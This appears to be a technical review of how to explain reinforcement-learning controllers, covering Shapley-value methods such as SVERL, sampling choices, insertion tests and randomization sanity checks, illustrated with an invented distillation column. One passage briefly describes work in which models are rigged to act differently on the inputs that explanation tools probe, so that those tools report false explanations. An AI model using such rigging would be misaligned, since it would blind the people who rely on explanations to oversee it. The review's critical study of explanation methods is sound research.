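The rules of the game don't require a player to know the score to choose a good move, but a network could still have learned to use it if certain scores coincided with certain good moves in training. SARFA's maps are some evidence that this network did not, but a better test would be to change only the displayed score and see whether the network's moves change.

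### What the action brings about

Before 2023, several research groups had computed Shapley values for learned controllers, mostly with the SHAP software package. Some applied the method to the policy and others to the value estimate. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that neither use shows what a reading contributes to the controller's performance.

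They argue that a value estimate always refers to the policy with all its readings. Hiding a reading from the estimate doesn't change how the policy acts in the calculation, but a controller that really lost the reading might act differently and earn less. Their example is a grid of four squares where each move costs one point, reaching the goal earns ten and the best move is always north. The return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. Someone who knows neither coordinate would estimate 8.5, and someone who learns that the square is in the lower row would estimate 8, so the vertical coordinate $y$ gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the policy would go north and earn 8 with or without $y$, so $y$ contributes nothing to performance.

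Shapley values for the policy have a different gap, in that they don't show whether a feature affects the return. For example, the road sign at the first junction determines which way the agent turns but makes no difference to the return.

For outcomes, Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), defines $v(C)$ as the return the policy would earn if it had only the readings in $C$ in the state being explained and acted normally in all other states. When readings are missing, the policy chooses each action as often as it normally would across all the states that match the known readings.

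The 2025 paper by Beechey and colleagues works through a grid in which a program starts in square 1 or square 2 with equal probability. From square 1 the best move is east, into square 2. From there, the way to the goal leads north through squares 3 and 4. Going north from square 1 is impossible, and each attempt costs a point. The program spends only one seventh of its time in square 1, so without either coordinate it would move east from there only one time in seven, and its average return would fall from 6 to 0. With $x$ alone it knows that it is in square 1 and earns 6. With $y$ alone it could be in square 1 or 2, with square 2 twice as likely, so it moves east one time in three and earns 4. The Shapley values are

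$$\phi_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(6-0)+(6-4)\bigr] = 4, \qquad \phi_y = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(4-0)+(6-6)\bigr] = 2$$

The same calculation for the value estimate in square 1 gives about −1.2 for $x$ and −0.5 for $y$, because both coordinates show that the goal is still some distance away. The $x$ reading lowers the estimate more, even though it helps the program more. Someone who took a negative prediction score to mean that a sensor was doing harm would therefore remove the more useful sensor.

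In 2023 Beechey and colleagues wrote that Shapley values for a value function have no relation to behaviour or performance. By 2025 they treated these values as legitimate explanations of predictions, which seems the better position. Limiting them to predictions is still slightly too strict for a deep Q-network, because they can also help explain its actions. Shapley values are linear, so subtracting an input's Shapley value for one action's Q-value from its Shapley value for another's gives the input's share of the gap between the two Q-values, and that gap decides the action.

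Outcome scores can also be misread. In 2025 the researchers reported that they had accidentally swapped the scores for a simulated taxi's $x$- and $y$-coordinates in their 2023 results. They had originally reported that the $y$-coordinate contributed much more to the taxi's performance than the $x$-coordinate, and had given a sensible reason, to do with picking up passengers in the wrong place.

### Cost and remaining assumptions

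An exact calculation needs a value for every subset of readings, each averaged over all states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) introduce FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to approximate this calculation. One network receives states with some readings blanked out and learns to match the full policy's action probabilities. Different states can look identical once readings are blank, so the network learns the average over them, which is the $v(C)$ needed to explain behaviour. Another network estimates the return of a policy that has only some readings in the state being explained. A further network outputs the Shapley values directly, so each new explanation takes one pass through it.

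Beechey and Şimşek compared the results with exact values on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for every network, though errors in one network carried over into the next. They also estimated behaviour scores for a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training took just under two million updates, about the same as for a version with 24 features. No one can compute exact scores for a game of that size, so the result shows that training settles, but not whether the scores are right. A variant that replaces the first network with single random samples roughly halved the training time in the small game.

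On a plant with a dozen sensors, continuous readings would be a bigger obstacle than the number of sensors, which have only 4,096 subsets. Beechey and Şimşek tested only games with discrete states and actions. They note that the method needs to know how often the policy visits each state, and that stored experience covers a large continuous space only sparsely. Coverage would be sparsest in the unusual conditions that force a takeover.

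Outcome scores also require the return that the policy would earn with readings missing. No plant would hide readings from a live controller to measure this, so engineers would have to use a simulator, like the one on which Yokogawa trained its algorithm, and the scores would be only as accurate as the simulator. SVERL's local scores hide a reading in only one state, but a failed instrument usually stays failed. The 2023 paper's global version, which hides the reading in every state, fits that case better.

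Beechey and colleagues prove that local behaviour and prediction scores average to zero for every sensor reading across the states the policy visits. A ranking of sensors for a whole year of operation therefore cannot use these averages and would need another measure, such as the absolute values of the scores.

### A warning mistaken for a cause

The cooling water at an imaginary distillation column is too warm to condense the vapour properly, so the next hour will be bad whatever the controller does with the steam valve. The controller's Q-values are 10 for leaving the valve alone and 11 for opening it, so it opens the valve. If the cooling-water temperature were normal, the Q-values would be 50 and 51, and the controller would still open the valve. If instead the composition analyser's reading were normal, the Q-value for opening would drop to 9, and the controller would leave the valve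 alone.

A display based on half the squared change gives the cooling water a score of 1600 and the analyser a score of 2. The operator sees cooling water ranked first and concludes that the controller is opening the valve because of it. If the analyser has drifted, the display has drawn the operator's attention away from the faulty instrument. An operator who then takes over may continue the controller's mistake by keeping the valve open until the water cools in the evening.

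A display based on SARFA could cause the opposite mistake. It gives the cooling water a score of zero, which is correct for the valve move, but an operator could conclude that the cooling water needs no attention.

Both displays would be more useful with a label such as "affects the valve" or "affects the forecast". Even a correctly labelled forecast stops applying once an operator takes over the valve, because a Q-value is calculated on the assumption that the policy will keep running the column. In a controller trained by proximal policy optimization, the value estimate is used only for training, so a ranking computed from it explains an output that never moves the valve.

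## What happens when an input is removed

Blurring part of a game frame, taking a piece off a chessboard and computing a Shapley value all compare a policy's behaviour with and without an input. But a network needs a number at every input, so removing an input means replacing its value with another number. Two reasonable choices of replacement can produce different explanations of the same policy.

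### Choosing a replacement

For images, the simplest replacement is black. Pac-Man has a black background, so painting over a ghost removes it and leaves a frame that could occur in a real game. On a bright background, a black patch adds a new object. Blurring mostly destroys fine detail, so a large area of one colour looks almost the same afterwards and gets a score near zero even if the policy depends on it. Random noise wipes out everything, but it produces a frame unlike any in training, so nothing in training shaped the network's response to it.

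For sensor readings, the closest equivalent to a black pixel is zero, but the meaning of zero depends on the scale. The invented column reports deviations from target, so a zero in place of the analyser's reading means that the product is exactly on target, which is still information. On a raw temperature scale, zero might mean a frozen column. The average over past operation is a safer replacement, but a column that alternates between two products may never run near its average.

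Averaging the policy's output over many replacement values avoids betting on one. *Marginal sampling* takes the missing readings from randomly chosen moments in the operating record, whatever the known readings are. *Conditional sampling* uses only moments at which the known readings had their present values. If $K$ is the set of known readings, $x$ the present state and $X$ a state from the record, the two versions of the value function in the Shapley formula are

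$$v_{\text{marg}}(K) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_K, X_{\bar K})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(K) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_K = x_K\bigr]$$

where $\bar K$ is the set of missing readings. Marginal sampling treats the missing readings as independent of the known ones. Conditional sampling requires knowledge of how the readings vary together, and with continuous readings hardly any past moment matches the present one exactly, so in practice someone has to fit a statistical model of the readings first. A poor fit then becomes another source of error in the explanation.

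Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional sampling for policies. They prove that, among all rules that use only the known readings, the result approximates the policy's action probabilities with the smallest mean squared error. They rejected two alternatives as ways to explain a finished policy. One is to train a new policy on fewer readings, but the new policy solves a different problem and may act quite differently from the original. The other is to feed in a special value that stands for "missing", but this value has no meaning for a policy that was not trained with it.

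Their driverless car example shows how much the scores depend on this choice. At the first junction, the sign's direction and distance each got a score of 0.25 for the right turn, because either was enough to identify the junction. If we assume instead that the car ignores distance and turns at random when it can't see the direction, the direction gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. The car turns right under both assumptions when it can see the whole sign. The scores differ only because we assumed different behavior when information on the sign is hidden, and nobody has observed that behavior.

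### Two sets of scores for one valve

In the invented column, the policy moves the valve by $4C$. The tray temperature $T$ and the analyser reading $C$ were always equal in training. Suppose both average 0 over the record and now read 2. The valve then moves by 8. If neither reading is known, the expected move is 0 under both kinds of sampling.

Under marginal sampling, knowing only $T$ leaves $C$ to chance. Its average is zero, so the expected move is 0. Knowing only $C$ gives a move of 8, whatever $T$ is. The Shapley values are

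$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0-0)+(8-8)\bigr] = 0, \qquad \phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(8-0)+(8-0)\bigr] = 8$$

Under conditional sampling, every moment in the record with $T = 2$ also has $C = 2$. Knowing only $T$ therefore gives an expected move of 8, exactly as knowing only $C$ does, and

$$\phi_T = \phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(8-0)+(8-8)\bigr] = 4$$

Here are the scores for this rule and for the two others that fit the training record equally well.

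| Rule the policy learned | Marginal scores for $T$ and $C$ | Conditional scores for $T$ and $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| $4C$ | 0 and 8 | 4 and 4 |
| $2T + 2C$ | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| $4T$ | 8 and 0 | 4 and 4 |

The conditional scores are the same in every row because they use only inputs on which the three rules agree. An operator who saw scores of 4 and 4 would probably conclude that the valve responds to both instruments, which is true of only one of the three rules.

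Conditional scores can improve when the readings disagree. If the analyser drifts up to 2 while the tray temperature stays on target, the valve moves by 8 and the analyser gets all 8 points. But suppose the analyser sticks at zero while the column runs cold, with $T = 2$. The valve doesn't move, yet the conditional scores are +4 for the tray temperature and −4 for the analyser. These scores wrongly suggest that the temperature is pushing the valve open and the analyser is holding it shut, when the policy doesn't use the temperature at all. The marginal scores are accurate, at zero for both readings, but they would hardly help an operator who wants to know why the controller isn't responding to a cold column.

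### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which kind of sampling is right. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) set out both cases in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, where they call marginal sampling "interventional" and conditional sampling "observational". The argument for marginal sampling is that it always gives a score of zero to an input the model never uses. But it also runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a hot tray with an analyser reading from a cold one, and what the model does there may have nothing to do with how it behaves in service.

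Some researchers took this dispute as a reason to give up on Shapley values for explanation, but Chen and colleagues argue that each kind of sampling suits a different purpose. In one experiment, they trained a linear model on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index, which they left out of the model, had a marginal score of zero but a nonzero conditional score, because it correlates with the inputs that the model did use. Chen and colleagues see a use for conditional scores in audits, where a lender might have removed a sensitive attribute from a model that still relies on a stand-in for it.

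A second experiment simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. When both kinds of score explained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than marginal scores did. Here the researcher wants to learn about biology and cares little which gene the model picked. But Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit from marginal scores by training a different model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional scores took six hours.

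For marginal sampling, their evidence comes from loans. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set the top features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is less impressive than it sounds. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and average inputs $\mu_i$, the marginal score is exactly

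$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

which is also exactly how much the output falls when feature $i$ goes to its average. (Their loan model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds that they measured.) The marginal ranking could hardly have lost. Still, an applicant who wants to know what to change does care about that quantity, so the test was at least a test of the right thing.

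An operator who asks which reading is moving the valve is in the same position as the applicant, and Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most explanations of this kind. The objection about impossible inputs is also weaker in a control room. A hot tray with a cold analyser reading never happened in training, but it happens when an instrument fails, and the operator needs to know what the policy does then. The objection still has some force because a network may treat small and large disagreements between instruments differently. Marginal sampling pairs the present reading of one instrument with any value the other has ever shown, while a drifting analyser is only slightly wrong at first.

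When the inputs are independent, the two kinds of sampling give the same scores, so Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of independent quantities. For the column, these could be the average of the two readings, $M = (T + C)/2$, and their difference, $D = C - T$. The rule $4C$ then becomes $4M + 2D$. While the instruments agree, all three candidate rules give the average a score of 8 and the difference a score of 0, which matches what can be learned from the record. If the analyser then drifts up to 2 with the tray on target, the marginal score for the difference is +4 for a policy that follows the analyser, −4 for one that follows the temperature and 0 for one that weighs them equally. Nobody seems to have tried this on a real controller.

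Even a perfectly faithful ranking can be unstable when inputs move together. If the engineers retrained the column's controller, it might learn $4T$ instead of $4C$, and the ranking would flip although the valve moved as before. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when equally good models use them differently. An operator who had learned from the display that the controller relies on the analyser could be wrong after the next software update. The broader argument also continues, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice of sampling as a source of controversy.

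Impossible inputs also make explanations easier to rig. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2020 in which Slack and colleagues made SHAP and another popular method, LIME, produce arbitrary explanations. Roughly, the rigged model behaves one way on real inputs and another way on the artificial ones that explanation methods generate, so the explanation describes behaviour that never occurs in real cases. In the same year, Huai and colleagues described attacks on explanations of reinforcement-learning policies, some through the policy's inputs and some through tampering with the model. On a plant, a misleading display is probably more likely to arise by accident than by rigging, because a policy happens to behave oddly on off-distribution inputs.

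### A robot arm and a lever

In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) compared two ways of removing inputs on a physical machine. They trained a policy in simulation to move a lever to a target angle with a small robot arm, then ran it on the real arm. The policy has eight inputs: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and desired angles. Its four outputs move the three joints and open or close the gripper.

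These inputs depend on one another, since moving a joint changes the distances. KernelSHAP, which uses marginal sampling, treats them as independent and so measures only each input's direct effect on the policy's output. Causal Shapley values also count indirect effects. To compute them, someone first lists the inputs in causal order. Setting an input then changes only the inputs after it in the list. Remman and colleagues put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper and the distances, and the lever's angle last.

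Remman and colleagues chose three moments from the real runs, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances, and the causal method gave more to the joint angles. While the arm was pulling, the two distances accounted for over half of the total KernelSHAP score on three of the four outputs. The researchers prefer the causal scores because the policy controls the joints, which is hard to do without knowing where they are. That is a good reason for a policy to use the joint angles, but it doesn't establish that this policy uses them. They don't report changing one distance in the network's input while keeping the joint angles fixed, which would have shown how much the policy responds to that distance directly.

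The lever's own angle got the lowest causal score overall as the gripper closed on the lever. This is hard to believe, and Remman and colleagues call it curious. They suspect that some of the angle's credit went to inputs higher up the list. The software also forced the target angle into the list, although that angle has no causal connection to any other input, and made the joints count as causes of the gripper's opening, which is not necessarily true.

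In the steam valve example, the causal scores depend on which input the engineer lists first. Take the rule $4C$ at $T = C = 2$. If temperature comes before composition, setting $T$ to 2 also changes $C$, and the scores are 4 for $T$ and 4 for $C$. If composition comes first, they are 0 for $T$ and 8 for $C$. Either order is defensible for a distillation column, because heating a tray changes its composition, and the composition also determines the temperature at which the tray boils. Causal scores may well suit an engineer who wants to know what physically warming the tray would do, but they don't suit an operator who suspects an instrument, because a faulty analyser changes its reading without changing anything else in the column.

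### Insertion and deletion tests

Researchers need a test to choose between the many ways of computing an attribution. A *deletion test* removes inputs in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each step. If the explanation is faithful, the output should collapse early. An *insertion test* starts with every input removed and restores the highest-scoring ones first, so the output should recover early if the explanation is faithful. Cheng and colleagues describe a common variant for reinforcement learning, in which researchers remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the controller performs worse.

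*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* applied insertion tests to five methods on four games, with 1,000 states from each game. The researchers left out deletion tests because they too closely resemble the way perturbation methods make their maps. The insertion test starts with a fully covered frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the picture. The map's score is the area under the resulting curve. The researchers tested each map four times, covering the frame with either black or random noise and tracking either the chosen action's Q-value or its advantage.

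The five methods differ in how they remove things:

- Occlusion sensitivity covers square patches with black or grey.
- The method of Greydanus and colleagues blurs circles.
- RISE darkens the frame through thousands of random masks and averages the results.
- LIME divides the frame into regions of similar colour, sets some of them to zero and fits a linear model to the outputs.
- SARFA, which scores how specifically a change affects the chosen action, works with any kind of removal, and the benchmark gave it black circles at first.

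The researchers tuned the methods' settings on the insertion test itself, trying 4,918 combinations on a small sample of states. Even with that advantage, no method did well on all four tests.

| How the test covers the frame | Best on the Q-value | Best on the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Occlusion with black patches | SARFA with black circles |
| Random noise | RISE in most games | All methods poor, and random maps best in Frostbite and Space Invaders |
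| Random noise, after a change of fill in two methods | Occlusion with grey patches in three games | SARFA with blur in Pac-Man and Frostbite, and occlusion with grey patches narrowly in Space Invaders |

In Breakout, the exception, LIME did best on most tests, and the results also varied most from state to state.

The random maps in the second row assign each pixel a random number unrelated to the policy. In two games they beat every real method at finding the pixels that matter for the choice of action. The researchers then changed only the filling, using grey patches instead of black ones for occlusion and a blur instead of black circles for SARFA, and kept the policies the same. Both methods now did well on the noise tests, but on the black tests they dropped to about the level of the random maps.

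So the tests mostly favored methods that removed pixels in a similar way to the test. This is circular because, if a network responds to a black patch as if it were an object, a method that uses black patches will give high scores to the places where that error changes the output most, and a test that uses black will confirm those scores. The agreement shows that the method computed what it was designed to compute, but not that a black patch was a fair stand-in for "nothing there". Leaving out the deletion test reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because an insertion test also needs something to fill the missing pixels.

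Some policies gave a higher Q-value to a completely covered frame than to the uncovered frame, another sign that the networks handled covered frames poorly. The curve for such a state falls as the picture returns, so an area computed from it measures almost nothing.

The researchers conclude more mildly that each method suits a narrow question, and that users should first decide which question they are asking. With black patches on Pac-Man, the question is which objects' presence mattered. They expect that their findings about fillings won't transfer directly to inputs other than images. But the circularity, which also affected the loan experiment, doesn't depend on pixels. Engineers who rank sensors by replacing readings with their averages, and then validate the ranking by replacing the top sensors' readings with their averages, have largely repeated their own calculation.

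A removal test can also fail to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Ralinirina and colleagues audited explanations of models that classify malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features, replacing the top-ranked features with their averages. For one model, the fidelity score for SHAP was 0.620 whether they removed 3 features or 82. They attribute this to the model's very high confidence, which makes its output shift by about the same amount whatever is removed. They also treat a high score as a sign of a good explanation, but the score is one minus the relative change in the output, so a high value means that removing the supposedly important features made little difference.

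### What no score of this kind can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that even a better Shapley method can't settle many everyday questions about a model. They consider someone who has only the attribution and wants to know how the model's output would respond if one input moved within a limited range of its present value, such as whether the output would rise or fall, or whether it would change at all.

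The theorem applies to attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the present output and the average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is *linear*, in the sense used here, if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the same score as it would from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so do integrated gradients, which add up derivatives along a straight line from a baseline to the present input. The theorem also requires the model to come from a class flexible enough to take the shape in question near the present input and vary freely elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Finally, the baseline must include some values outside the range that the person is asking about, which it nearly always does.

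Under these conditions, any rule for reading an answer off the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If the question is whether the input matters, sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" when it does and specificity is the chance of answering "no" when it doesn't, each for the model in the class where that chance is lowest. Tossing a coin instead of using the scores gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

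Two policies for the invented column show why. Suppose the column has only ever been in two states, $T = C = 2$ and $T = C = -2$, equally often. One policy moves the valve by $2T + 2C$. The other, more cautious policy moves it by $4C$ if the two readings are within one unit of each other, and otherwise holds it still. At $T = C = 2$ the marginal scores are 4 and 4 for both policies. When the cautious policy is scored with only one reading known, the other reading is 2 half the time and −2 half the time. The valve moves by 8 in the first case and stays still in the second, so the expected move is 4 whichever reading is known. Now let the temperature alone read half a unit lower. The $2T + 2C$ policy moves the valve by 7 instead of 8, and the cautious policy still moves it by 8. Both policies have the same scores, so nobody could predict this difference from them. The cautious policy's scores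 at the present state depend partly on what it does far from that state. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any such question and any score, the class contains models that share that score but for which the answer differs.

The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that nobody can rely on the scores without knowing more about the model, but not that the scores for any particular controller are wrong. A trained network might behave far better than the worst one in its class. Bilodeau and colleagues respond to this in two ways. They prove that the sign of the score is still wrong at least a quarter of the time for a family of very simple one-input models to which the main theorem doesn't apply. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores could be used to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the feature had much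 effect at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing on both questions.

None of those networks was a reinforcement-learning policy, so the experiments apply to a plant only by analogy. Their tabular data is the closest match to a controller with a dozen sensors. On that data, plain gradients and LIME could do better than SHAP, while on images every method did about as well as guessing.

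Despite the theorem, marginal Shapley values are right for a linear model, as they were for the rule $4C$. A gradient also reliably detects whether a sufficiently small change in an input matters, though how small depends on the network. The theorem does not apply to conditional Shapley values when inputs are correlated, because they then lack the linearity property. For example, $4C$ is a sum of separate functions in which $T$ has no part, yet $T$ gets 4 points. This is not a reason to use conditional Shapley values, since they failed to distinguish three different rules.

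The last option is to skip the scores, change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once someone has stated the question precisely, this brute-force approach can outperform many elaborate attribution methods. To establish the right answers in their own experiments, they made 20 copies of each example with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range. The same procedure on a controller with twelve readings takes 240 runs of the policy, far fewer than the 4,096 subsets in an exact Shapley calculation. It would miss cases in which either of two readings is enough on its own to hold a valve shut. Varying every pair of readings over the same grid would catch those cases and takes 26,400 runs, which is still little computation for a small network.

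## Randomizing the network to test an explanation

Insertion and deletion tests alter the input, so their results depend on what the tester puts in place of a missing pixel or reading. A randomization test alters the policy instead. The tester replaces the learned weights with random numbers, runs the explanation method again on the same input and compares the two explanations.

The test replaces a policy's weights with random numbers and checks whether the explanation changes. The weights contain what the policy has learned, and a faithful explanation depends on what the policy has learned, so an explanation that stays the same is not faithful.

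Suppose the controller of the invented column computes its valve change as $w_T T + w_C C$, where $T$ is the tray temperature and $C$ is the analyser reading, and training has set the weights to 0 and 4. The gradient is the pair of weights, so if the tester replaces them with −1.3 and 0.6, the gradient changes and $T$ now ranks above $C$ by magnitude. A display that always put the tray temperature first would not change, so it would fail the test.

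The argument also assumes that a faithful explanation of the random network would be different. With two sensors and random weights, the analyser still has the larger effect half the time, and in those cases a faithful ranking should not change. Most later criticism of the test concerns this assumption.

### Image classifiers and edge detectors

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They had noticed that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may take it as evidence that the classifier looked at the bird, even when the method has only traced the edges in the picture.

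In their main procedure, cascading randomization, they randomized the output layer first and then worked back towards the input without restoring any layer. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 stages. At each stage they computed a new map and compared it with the original using three measures. The first, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it once with the signs of the scores and once without. The second, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The third is the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the direction of the edges in each part of a map.

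Plain gradients and GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer, passed the test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which makes the pictures cleaner.

With integrated gradients, the bird was still recognizable after several stages of randomization. The rank correlation without signs stayed high, but the correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues trace this to the method's last step, which multiplies the gradient by the input. Bright pixels then get large scores whatever the gradient is, and the change in the network shows only in the signs. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) left out the multiplication in *Investigating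 Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, the SSIM between the original and randomized maps fell by almost half. On a text classifier, randomizing the network changed the explanations with or without the multiplication.

The same multiplication occurs in the marginal Shapley value of a linear controller, which is the weight times the difference between the reading and its average. Suppose one of twelve readings is five standard deviations from its average and the others are half a standard deviation from theirs. With normally distributed random weights, the unusual reading still gets the largest absolute score about 85% of the time. It does contribute most to the controller's output in those cases, so the ranking is faithful even though it survives randomization, and a tester who ignored the signs would reject a sound method.

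### Atari policies

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* applied cascading randomization to its five perturbation methods. The researchers randomized the networks for the same four games from the output layer back and compared the maps using rank correlation, SSIM and HOG, again on 1,000 states from each game. They also compared each original map with a sign-reversed copy of the new one and kept the higher similarity, so that a map would not pass merely because its signs had flipped.

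Most of the methods depended on the weights about as much as the best methods in earlier tests on image classifiers. The exceptions were LIME and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps hardly changed when the output layer was randomized. This is a serious fault, because the output layer most directly influences which action the policy chooses.

To find the cause, the researchers tried two variants of the blurring method. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. But when they changed the formula from half the squared change over all actions to the change in the chosen action's Q-value, the maps became far more dependent on the weights. They think the original formula picks up a general increase in entropy across the outputs.

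The algebra suggests a more specific reason. If $h$ is the list of values in the last hidden layer, $h'$ the same list after blurring and $W$ the matrix of output weights, the formula becomes

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W(h - h')\rVert^2$$

For $k$ actions and independent random weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, $S$ averages $\tfrac{1}{2}k\sigma^2\lVert h-h'\rVert^2$ over all draws. So each spot's score mostly reflects how far blurring moves the hidden layer, which the tester has not yet randomized. A single draw comes closer to this average as the number of actions grows. The trained network's map will look much like the randomized network's if its Q-values also change most where the hidden layer does. The score for a single action also depends on the direction in which the hidden layer moves, so it is more sensitive to the weights.

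If this is right, the fault should disappear in a controller with only one valve, because with a single output the squared change and the plain change rank the sensors in the same order, apart from signs. The fault could return in a controller that moves several valves at once. The researchers themselves expect the finding to hold for inputs other than images, as long as the policy chooses among discrete actions.

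LIME passed on rank correlation and SSIM, but its HOG similarity was very high, probably because of how LIME draws its maps and not because it ignores what the network learned. LIME divides the frame into regions and gives every pixel in a region the same score. The regions depend only on the frame, so the maps for the trained and randomized networks have edges in the same places, and HOG measures edges.

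A smaller test from two years earlier also shows that high similarity does not by itself make an explanation method unfaithful. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomized only the last layer of a classifier and reported the rank correlation between explanations before and after for seven methods. SHAP had the lowest correlation, at 0.11, and plain gradients had 0.30. Leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time and records the change, had the highest, at 0.49, which makes it the worst of the seven by this measure. Yet for a given choice of replacement value, its scores are exactly the effects of removing each input.

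### Noise can pass and faithful maps can fail

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found a similar conflict in large image classifiers. Guided backpropagation did badly in the randomization test but was clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients at finding the patches that lowered the classifier's confidence when blurred. Occlusion tests like this have faults too, but the gap was wide enough to need an explanation.

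They traced part of the problem to the similarity measures. SSIM includes the covariance between two maps, which is zero on average if either map is pure noise. A method that gave every pixel a new random number would therefore get nearly the best possible result while giving the viewer no information. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so they may do well in the test partly because of noise rather than sensitivity to what the network learned.

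The order of randomization also matters. If the early layers carry no signal from the surface of a lake, later layers can't respond to it whatever their weights are, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the later layers are randomized. Strong signals from the early layers tend to remain strong. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two equally large groups of signals, one ten times as strong as the other. When the strong group raises the neuron's input, Binder and colleagues' theorem gives a chance of about 3% that the weak group raises it by more. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In one such network, the class scores were still clearly correlated with the original scores after a single layer was randomized, so a faithful explanation should have stayed partly the same.

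Binder and colleagues accept the original premise that an explanation should depend on the weights. They conclude that a method can only pass or fail the test, and that among methods that pass, a larger change doesn't mean a better explanation. A small plant controller avoids some of these difficulties because a tester can randomize all of its layers at once.

Randomizing every layer doesn't help if the input itself leads the trained and random networks to the same explanation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) gives the example of handwritten digits on a blank background, one of the tasks in the original study. The digit is the only thing in the picture, so a correct map for the trained network highlights it, and a map for a random network may reasonably do so too. The similarity between the maps then can't be used to judge the explanation method.

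They designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the images and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, so that only one of the two determined the label. Guided backpropagation's maps now changed visibly with training, and in the tasks with several objects they highlighted the relevant one.

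This refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But it doesn't make the method safe to use on the original tasks, where a viewer still can't tell a trained network's map from a random one's. Yona and Greenfeld don't defend the method in general, and they worry that a test both plain gradients and guided backpropagation can pass is too weak to help anyone choose between them.

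The same doubt applies to the Atari results. Only the ball and paddle move in Breakout, so a random network could well react to them. Most methods passed despite this, so the doubt matters more for interpreting failures than passes.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One, a "smooth" version of the test, averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, so that noise in a method's explanations raises its score less. Gradient methods did worse under this version, and the gap between the best and worst methods narrowed a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

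Their "efficient" version doesn't compare the two explanations input by input. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original explanation, $\hat e$ is the explanation of the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many values. Guided backpropagation now ranked above plain gradients, the reverse of the original finding. A baseline of random scores usually ranked low, but not always last. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the original test and both revisions on a scale from 0 to 1, and every rating fell between 0.5 and 0.75.

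The efficient version is a poor choice for a plant because a histogram doesn't record which input got which score. In the invented column, scores of 0 for the tray temperature and 4 for the analyser have the same entropy as scores of 4 and 0, so the test wouldn't detect a swap between the two instruments.

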